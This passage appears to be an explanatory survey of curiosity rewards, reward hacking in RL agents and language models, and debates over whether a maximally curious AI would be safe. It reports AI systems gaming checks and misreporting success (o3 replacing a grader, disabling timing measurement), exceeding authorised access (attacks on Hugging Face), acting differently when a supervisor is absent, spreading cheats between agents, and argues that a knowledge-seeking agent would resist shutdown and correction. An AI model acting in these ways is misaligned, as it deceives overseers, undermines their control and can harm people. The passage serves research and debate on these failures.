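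Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward on DoorKey and gave them a free reset button. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with the task reward alone had averaged 29%. Metoyer had predicted the drop before running the test, because agents earned reward for resetting whenever any needs had built up.

The environments used for the search did not include the button, so the search could not favour rewards that would withstand one. Metoyer recommends adding likely exploits to those environments. This would cover only the exploits that designers can anticipate, and the experiment did not test the recommendation. The button test also covered only one of the selected rewards, with the same learning algorithm as before.

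### A hack that needed two rewards

An intrinsic reward can also give an agent the skills it needs to exploit the task reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found this in the dungeon game NetHack, using a method called Motif. A language model read pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It rewarded the agent for promising messages, but gave a smaller reward each time the same message came up again in an episode. Motif therefore combines a language model's knowledge of the game with a simple form of novelty.

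In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents with the task reward alone made no progress, and neither did agents with the novelty bonus RND. Agents with both Motif and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of games.

Yet these agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. Hallucination makes other monsters appear as random characters, so the agents stayed near a monster without attacking it. If it looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted it as the Oracle.

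Agents trained with the task reward alone did not find this trick, and agents trained with Motif's reward alone played in ways that looked sensible to people. When the two were combined, Motif's reward helped the agents survive and explore, and the task reward then rewarded them for the hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". According to *AI Finds A Way*, earlier algorithms had not uncovered the hack, possibly because they were not good enough at exploring. An environment may therefore seem free of exploits only because no agent tested in it was capable enough to find them.

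The outcome also depended on details a designer could easily overlook. Rewording the language model's instructions without really changing their meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Another version of the task removed the known hack by not counting success during a hallucination. Motif's intrinsic reward was still useful there, and the agent did well, though with a lower success rate.

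### Keeping the reward sparse

The strongest case for curiosity is that it may let designers avoid exploitable rewards. If a curiosity bonus can get the agent to its first successes, the designer can keep a sparse reward for success and leave out the extra rewards for progress.

To win the game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. This happens too rarely to train an agent, so designers usually reward the game's score instead. *AI Finds A Way* reports that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

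Motif suggests that designers don't need to use the score as a reward. Agents trained only on its intrinsic reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. In other tasks, agents received a task reward of 50 only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with that reward alone, or with RND added, never reached those levels, whereas agents using Motif made substantial progress. But Motif relies on information about the game from a language model, so these results don't show that novelty alone would be enough.

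An ordinary novelty bonus had mixed results in Metoyer's second set of experiments. On DoorKey, adding it to the sparse task reward raised the number of successful runs from 8 to 17 out of 20. On two harder tasks, no run succeeded with or without it. On one of these, the harder KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in all 20 runs when they had needs tied specifically to the key and the locked door. A designer who knows which steps matter can still get much better results by rewarding them, and may accept some risk of exploitation to do so.

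Agents can exploit a curiosity bonus too, but this may be easier to fix. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned a reward for unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Its designer raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn the reward, and the agent moved on. A curiosity bonus can also fade once the agent has explored, whereas a reward for killing monsters remains available for as long as the designer uses it.

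This approach still depends on an accurate test of success. The reward for finding the Oracle was as sparse as possible, but agents learned to collect it without finding the Oracle. Without rewards for progress, agents can exploit the task reward mainly through flaws in the test of success. A designer can inspect one test more carefully than a long list of rewards, but an agent that explores well is also more likely to find the test's flaws.

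## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can already write plausible code and follow instructions when reinforcement learning begins, because it has been trained on text. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is one answer or one series of commands on a computer. In maths and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests.

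A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that has no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, whether it solves the problem or passes the check without solving it.

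### Boat Race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small environments where the agent receives one reward and a second, hidden score measures what the researchers want. One of them, Boat Race, is a version of CoastRunners. The boat moves around a square track of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The hidden score rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for each anticlockwise one.

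A boat that sails laps enters an arrow tile on every second move, so every two moves it gains 3 points and loses 2, for a net of 1. A boat that keeps stepping on and off one arrow tile earns the same. Over 50 moves, both earn 25, but the hidden score is 50 for the laps and 0 for the back-and-forth. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and both went back and forth instead of completing the race.

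Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text. Each model received the grid as characters, the four possible moves, and its own last few steps. The prompt did not explain the goal or the rewards. The table shows average results over 50 moves, where "observed" means the reward that the environment gives.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
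|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved around the track until step 36, then went back and forth between two cells. Its written reasoning described the oscillation, but it continued. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking. The averages make that doubtful, because a boat that looped all the time would have an observed reward of 25 and a hidden score of 0. GPT-5-mini's average hidden score was higher than its average observed reward and corresponds to about one and a half laps. It also had no information about the rewards, so it may just have got lost.

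Training had a much clearer effect. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, and all four learned the two-cell loop. For the 7B model, the gap between observed reward and hidden score grew from almost nothing to about 22. The hidden score also rose, from −23 to about 0, because the model stopped drifting anticlockwise, but it stayed far below the 50 that laps would have earned.

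### Why more exploration did not close the gap

Çağatan and Zhao explain the loop as a failure to explore, caused by the model's competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest source of reward from the start. GRPO then reinforces the behavior that did best in each group of attempts, and the model settles on it before ever trying a full lap. Like the maze agents, the model commits early, but it does so because of what it already knows.

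They first tried a prompt that told the model to value unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. They tested it in Absent Supervisor, where a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty of 30 for that tile only when a supervisor is present, in half the episodes, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. With the new prompt, the model explored more at first, but once it had found the shortcut it settled on the same policy as before. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did a more precise way of assigning credit to individual steps.

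An entropy bonus did not help either. The models learned the same exploits with a weight of 0.01, and their output became incoherent with a weight of 0.1. The bonus encourages variety in each token, but to complete a lap of the track, the model must stick with a different plan for eight moves.

Exploration is only part of the explanation, though. In Boat Race, laps and the loop produce the same sequence of rewards, so a model that discovered laps would have no reason to prefer them. In Absent Supervisor, the exploit earns more reward than the safe behaviour. The short path earns 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one, while the safe path always earns 41. An agent that always took the short path would average 32. The 14B model averaged about 40, so it had probably learned to take the safe path when the supervisor was there and the short path when it wasn't. Its hidden score was about 25.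 Both results are close to those of the best policy for the observed reward, which averages 44 and has a hidden score of 29.

Better exploration could have helped in Island Navigation, where the observed reward is correct. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. A quick death loses only a few points, while wandering for 50 steps loses 50, so GRPO reinforced the quick deaths. One run of the 14B model escaped this local optimum and reached the goal reliably.

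When the observed reward is wrong, the agent needs other information. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write rules for itself after each round of attempts, without changing its parameters. In one task, the agent was not supposed to push a box into a corner. The model pushed it there when it saw only the reward, but usually learned to go around when it received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. The warnings came from the hidden score, so this works only if someone can recognise a dangerous step.

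In Boat Race, the same model sailed clockwise from the start, but reflecting on the reward alone usually made its performance worse. Gallego calls this reward hacking. However, the typical observed reward fell from 10 to −5 along with the hidden score, so the model was also failing to earn the proxy reward. With only three runs, the decline could be largely because the model happened to write poor rules by chance.

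### Hacks in coding and agent tasks

A programming task offers many more ways to exploit a check than a grid of eight tiles does. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several exploits by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that METR, an independent evaluator, tested before its release. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the true running time. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its code with one that always reported success.

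METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. A possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, so it hardly had to search for an exploit, though the tasks were also harder.

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could describe what its users wanted. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference on one task, where o3 planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the higher rate could be due to chance.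 METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although people had a financial incentive to score well.

The model received no reward in any of these runs. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and then also cheated on similar tasks. Later evidence supports this. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 when human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model tended to do what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew stronger as training went on.

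Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also collects cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on real software problems, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix. In July, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to a test. They had already spent over two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems during training, so training could have reinforced that behaviour.

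More capable models do not consistently reward hack more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which hacking generally increased with capability, though one developer's models were the exception in each, and a third in which it decreased. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises, with no clear trend by capability. AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability. In contrast, larger networks often did more harm among the small agents that Pan and colleagues studied, but those agents had no training against cheating.

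Developers have partly reduced the problem. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks, based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

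Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task. The cheating rates on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often a model cheats on ordinary work, where an honest solution would also pass.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that works with others can pick up an exploit from them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but they could submit honest code that failed or report the fault.

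When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

A teammate's cheat leads other agents to cheat partly because it shows them how. When Vaid gave agents working alone a piece of code that cheated, without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Approval also seems to matter. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen an example, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. That sentence describes the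 proxy reward, and many agents acted on it rather than on the explicit rule.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was recorded as accepted.

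Results are mixed on whether the cheating habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Cheating also did not spread to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, they show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

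### When training fails to produce hacking

Some models are surprisingly slow to learn reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce it deliberately in order to test ways of detecting it. The researchers wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check and included hints about the exploits. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Although the researchers tried many variations of the set-up, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that a weak test had missed.

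The group then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits. Despite this similar ability, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases when the prompt didn't ask for hacks, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

That inclination matters because GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if it appears in the group of attempts the model makes at a problem. With eight attempts per group, a model that tries an exploit in one attempt out of 1,000 will produce one in fewer than 1% of groups. If it tries an exploit in 25% of attempts, 90% of groups will contain one. A model's habits before reinforcement learning can therefore determine whether it discovers a hack in a reasonable time. EleutherAI offers the slow change in Qwen's habits only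 as a possible explanation, and a longer training run might have ended differently.

### Loss of variety

The same mechanism limits how many legitimate solutions a model discovers. Suppose that in eight attempts at a problem, the model succeeds five times with algebra and once with geometry, and fails twice. All six successes have the same advantage, but training reinforces algebra five times and geometry only once. Over many updates, the model may stop using geometry altogether, even though it works just as well. Entropy collapse is the general loss of randomness in a model's output. It makes training less useful because eight nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

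Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new solutions or only makes them more reliable at finding ones they could already produce. The average score can't settle this. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average rises from 5.5% to 47.5%, but the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. Given 256 attempts at each, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second.

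Researchers also measure how many problems a model solves at least once in several attempts. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with GRPO. On AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, the untrained model solved about 8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained model solved about 42%. The trained model therefore solved problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts.

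This still doesn't prove the solutions were new. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has only a 15% chance of doing so in 16 attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. Some of the increase may also come from learning to present answers in the form the checker requires.

The distinction blurs when a solution has many steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. This can be described as sharpening, because the model could already do every step, but it also lets the model solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before. For hacking, EleutherAI found mostly sharpening. Training on examples made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions, including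 an exploit that some models used only after training.

### A curiosity bonus for language models

Dai and colleagues tried to preserve variety by rewarding curiosity. They first tried counting how often each chain of reasoning had appeared, which requires deciding when two chains are the same. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and grouped similar lists into cells. Most answers landed in the same few cells, so counting visits to a cell was almost useless for judging whether the reasoning was new.

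Their main method instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. For an answer o with T tokens to a question q, the bonus is the average surprise per token,

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₍<ₜ₎)

where o₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before token t. An answer that the model was very likely to write has a low B, and an unusual one has a high B. The reward for training is then

r̃ = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

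where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ sets the cap on the bonus, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

For illustration, let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, α = 1 and κ = 3.

| Answer | Average surprise | Reward without cap | Reward with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
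| Wrong, confident | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.67 |
| Nonsense | 5 | 4 | −0.67 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Without a cap on the bonus, the best policy would be to write nonsense, because random words stay surprising however long training continues, like the pictures on the noisy TV. To prevent this reward hacking, Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the original reward, so with their settings a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one.

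A second version works with PPO and uses several critics that share most of one network. Each critic learns from a different sample of the data, and the bonus is larger where their predictions disagree more. Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, this disagreement approximates a count-based bonus. In their experiments, the disagreement shrank during training, as a count-based bonus would.

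The gains were modest. On four sets of maths problems, the surprise bonus raised GRPO's average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. With 4 or 16 critics, PPO improved from 46.5% to about 48.5%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, GRPO solved 48.5% of them at least once in 16 attempts with the bonus and 41.9% without it, a difference of about two problems. All these results come from one fairly small model.

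The bonus's effect depended on how its weight ω changed during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly. The bonus also slowed the loss of entropy and kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during training with plain GRPO.

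A maths problem with a known answer is hard to cheat on, so these experiments do not show what such a bonus would do when the check has a loophole. Judging by its formula, the bonus could increase reward hacking. If a model that normally writes honest code tries an exploit for the first time and passes the tests, the program scores the exploit as a correct and unusual answer, which is what the bonus rewards most. The cap would not prevent this, because it only stops surprise from outweighing the result of the check.

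## Would an AI whose goal is curiosity be safe?

In most work on intrinsic rewards, curiosity helps an agent learn some other task. Elon Musk has proposed making curiosity an AI's main goal. TechCentral reported that when Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said the company would try to make its AI "maximally curious" rather than explicitly program morality into it. He expected that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity".

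### Why a curious AI might spare people

Musk had made a similar argument that April. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023) reports that he compared humans to chimpanzees, which he said people respect and would not exterminate.

Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quotes two reasons Musk gave for preferring curiosity to moral rules. One is that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. The other is that an AI that has learned what its developers call good has also learned the opposite, and might switch to it. Alexander sympathises with the first reason but sees little evidence for the second. If such reversals happened, a curious AI could also start to prefer dull moon rocks to people.

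In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed some of the first curiosity rewards, predicted that AIs smarter than people would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. He thought they would later become more interested in other AIs and move into space, where there is far more sunlight. He did not expect them to exterminate people, just as people have no desire to exterminate frogs, though he admitted that humans have wiped out many species by accident.

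Schmidhuber's forecast is less reassuring than Musk's. In his forecast, AIs lose interest in people once they understand them, and after that people are safe mainly because the AIs are busy elsewhere.

### Being interesting is not the same as being well treated

Alexander's main objection is that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn a great deal about them and move on to something else.

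Suppose, for example, that an AI's only reward is information gain, and studying humanity yields 100 units in the first year and half as much each year after that. A physics experiment using the same resources would yield 10 units every year. Studying people would yield more for the first four years, but only 6.25 units in the fifth, when the AI would gain more by switching to the experiment. Real people keep doing new things, so the decline would be slower, but the AI would still compare them with everything else it could study.

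A reward for surprise would not run out in this way, because people never become fully predictable. But random noise is even less predictable, and Alexander suggests that an AI whose curiosity depended on complexity, in the sense of unpredictability, might want to replace people with noise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

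### Musk's answers

Musk restated the proposal in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know where humanity is heading, and so will care about humanity's future. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

Musk replied that an AI needs variety as well as quantity. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and that the AI would never see how humanity might have developed. Zvi Mowshowitz responds, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that an AI that valued variety could make the robots different from each other. He adds that the question of where humanity is heading is easiest to answer if humanity has no future.

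Musk has a point that an AI with the resources of many star systems would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. But this is a reason to keep people in existence, not to treat them well, and it holds only while the AI thinks they are worth even that small sacrifice. Musk also calls these outcomes "only probabilities" and does not think people could control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

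Musk has also linked curiosity to honesty. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn about it, and decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that developers should not make an AI lie. Mowshowitz instead sees a machine that followed its instructions in a way nobody wanted, which is much closer to reward hacking.

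Patel asked how xAI would prevent reward hacking if AIs produced designs that people could not check. Musk answered that reality is the best test, because an engine that breaks the laws of physics will not run. Patel pointed out that an AI could build a working engine and still deceive people about what it had done. A physical test therefore removes some exploits but doesn't show whether the AI is honest with people. Musk agreed that developers also need tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and attempts at deception inside its neural network.

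By October 2026 the proposal had changed little. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of Musk's conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, again presents truth-seeking and curiosity as the key to a safe AI. It compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans observe from a distance and do not try to rule. The comparison answers the fear of extermination, but chimpanzees have no say in how large the reserve is or what happens in it, and the people who protect them have motives besides curiosity.

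### Agents that want only knowledge

Theorists have defined idealised agents whose only goal is knowledge. Such an agent starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could describe and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two versions. An entropy-seeking agent maximises its expected surprise, so noise distracts it. An information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013, maximises its expected information gain and ignores noise.

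In a deterministic world the two goals are the same, because every surprise also rules out some of the possible environments. Both agents then learn to pursue their goal as well as if they had known the environment. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that these agents have an easier task than ordinary ones because they never have to choose between exploring and collecting reward.

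The information-seeking agent is probably the clearest model of a maximally curious AI, and it avoids the noisy TV problem. But it values only information. If two experiments are equally informative and one of them kills people, the agent is indifferent between them, and it chooses the deadly one if that one is even slightly more informative.

This agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would learn nothing afterwards. Musk makes a similar point in favour of his plan: "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist." But a motive to stay switched on is a drawback for people who want to correct a mistake. Alexander notes that if an AI follows orders, its developers can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. If curiosity is its basic goal, they may not be able to correct it later.

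### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Thorough exploration can also be dangerous when the agent pursues an ordinary reward. Most of the guarantees for small environments assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because each episode starts afresh. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption.

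They considered agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Let V\*(h) be the best value an agent could achieve after a history h, and V(h) the value it does achieve. Value here means expected future reward, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history grows. This is a modest standard in one respect. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is now, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

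The theorem also assumes that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings its value arbitrarily close to 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated. An advanced agent that could no longer do anything that might destroy it would have lost much of its ability to act.

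To see why, suppose the agent keeps passing a lever. It has pulled the lever 50 times, gained nothing, and never pulls it again. Now imagine another world that is identical except that the 51st pull brings maximum reward forever. Everything the agent ever sees fits both worlds equally well. In the imagined world, the agent could get a value of 1 by pulling the lever once more, but because it never does, its actual value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't optimal in that world, which contradicts the guarantee.

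The same argument works for the 52nd pull and every later one, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. The argument also extends to plans with several steps. If each pull has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls, about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000, and zero chance of surviving over unlimited time.

Cohen and colleagues give a more human example. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule it out.

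The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to a disaster that harms people but leaves the agent intact. But it gives no timescale and applies only to agents with this very demanding guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, lacks this guarantee and may stop exploring.

In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss a better reward, but that may be a sensible trade-off for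 an agent that can't undo its mistakes.

### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. When it expects to learn enough from watching the mentor, it is likely to let the mentor choose the next actions. It learns how the environment works and how the mentor behaves by observing those actions.

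They proved that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, but would have to gain unlimited information if it kept deferring with some fixed probability. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately what the mentor's behaviour would earn, and would change its own behaviour if that earned less.

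They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents with guarantees of asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, because the other agents had no access to what the mentor knew.

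The proofs don't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because its exploration is only as safe as the mentor and it can still enter a trap that it wrongly believes to be rewarding. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child can break an arm but not a neck. Musk's plan has no one in the parent's role once the AI is far more capable than people.

### Where an AI's curiosity would come from

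This assumes that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity they intend. Alexander doubts it, because training can produce a different goal from the intended one, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to ignore the coin. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curiously, and it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. A powerful enough AI could achieve that by destroying the solar system, because empty space would leave it nothing to be uncertain about.

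Yudkowsky and Soares point to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. The instruction was not about curiosity, so the episode is only indirect evidence, but it shows how far a model's behaviour can stray from what its developers intended.

Curious behaviour is also poor evidence of a curious goal. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares argues that an AI pursuing almost any difficult aim will investigate whatever surprises it because knowledge is useful, even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. A commenter objects that this doesn't explain how an AI becomes capable enough to plan its investigations.

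Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built on the same principles as the brain, accepts both points in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026). He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part that steers it with innate drives, which act as rewards. He thinks a brain-like AI would need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing and can't work out what would be useful to learn. Developers could probably switch the drive off later, because an AI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, would by then have learned that seeking information helps.

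Byrnes also doubts that curiosity alone would make an AI interested in people. It might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a simple mathematical rule that generates complex behavior. Newborn babies seem to have a separate mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he expects an AI to need something similar.

Curiosity alone would not make an AI kind. Byrnes attributes human kindness and guilt to social instincts, which he thinks are separate from the drives intelligence requires. His evidence includes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who understood the world, themselves and language but seemed to lack some of these instincts. His argument applies less directly to language models, which learn about people from text before they are trained with rewards. He expects developers of brain-like AI to include a curiosity drive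 because their systems won't work without one, but social instincts would be missing unless researchers worked out how they function and persuaded developers to add them.
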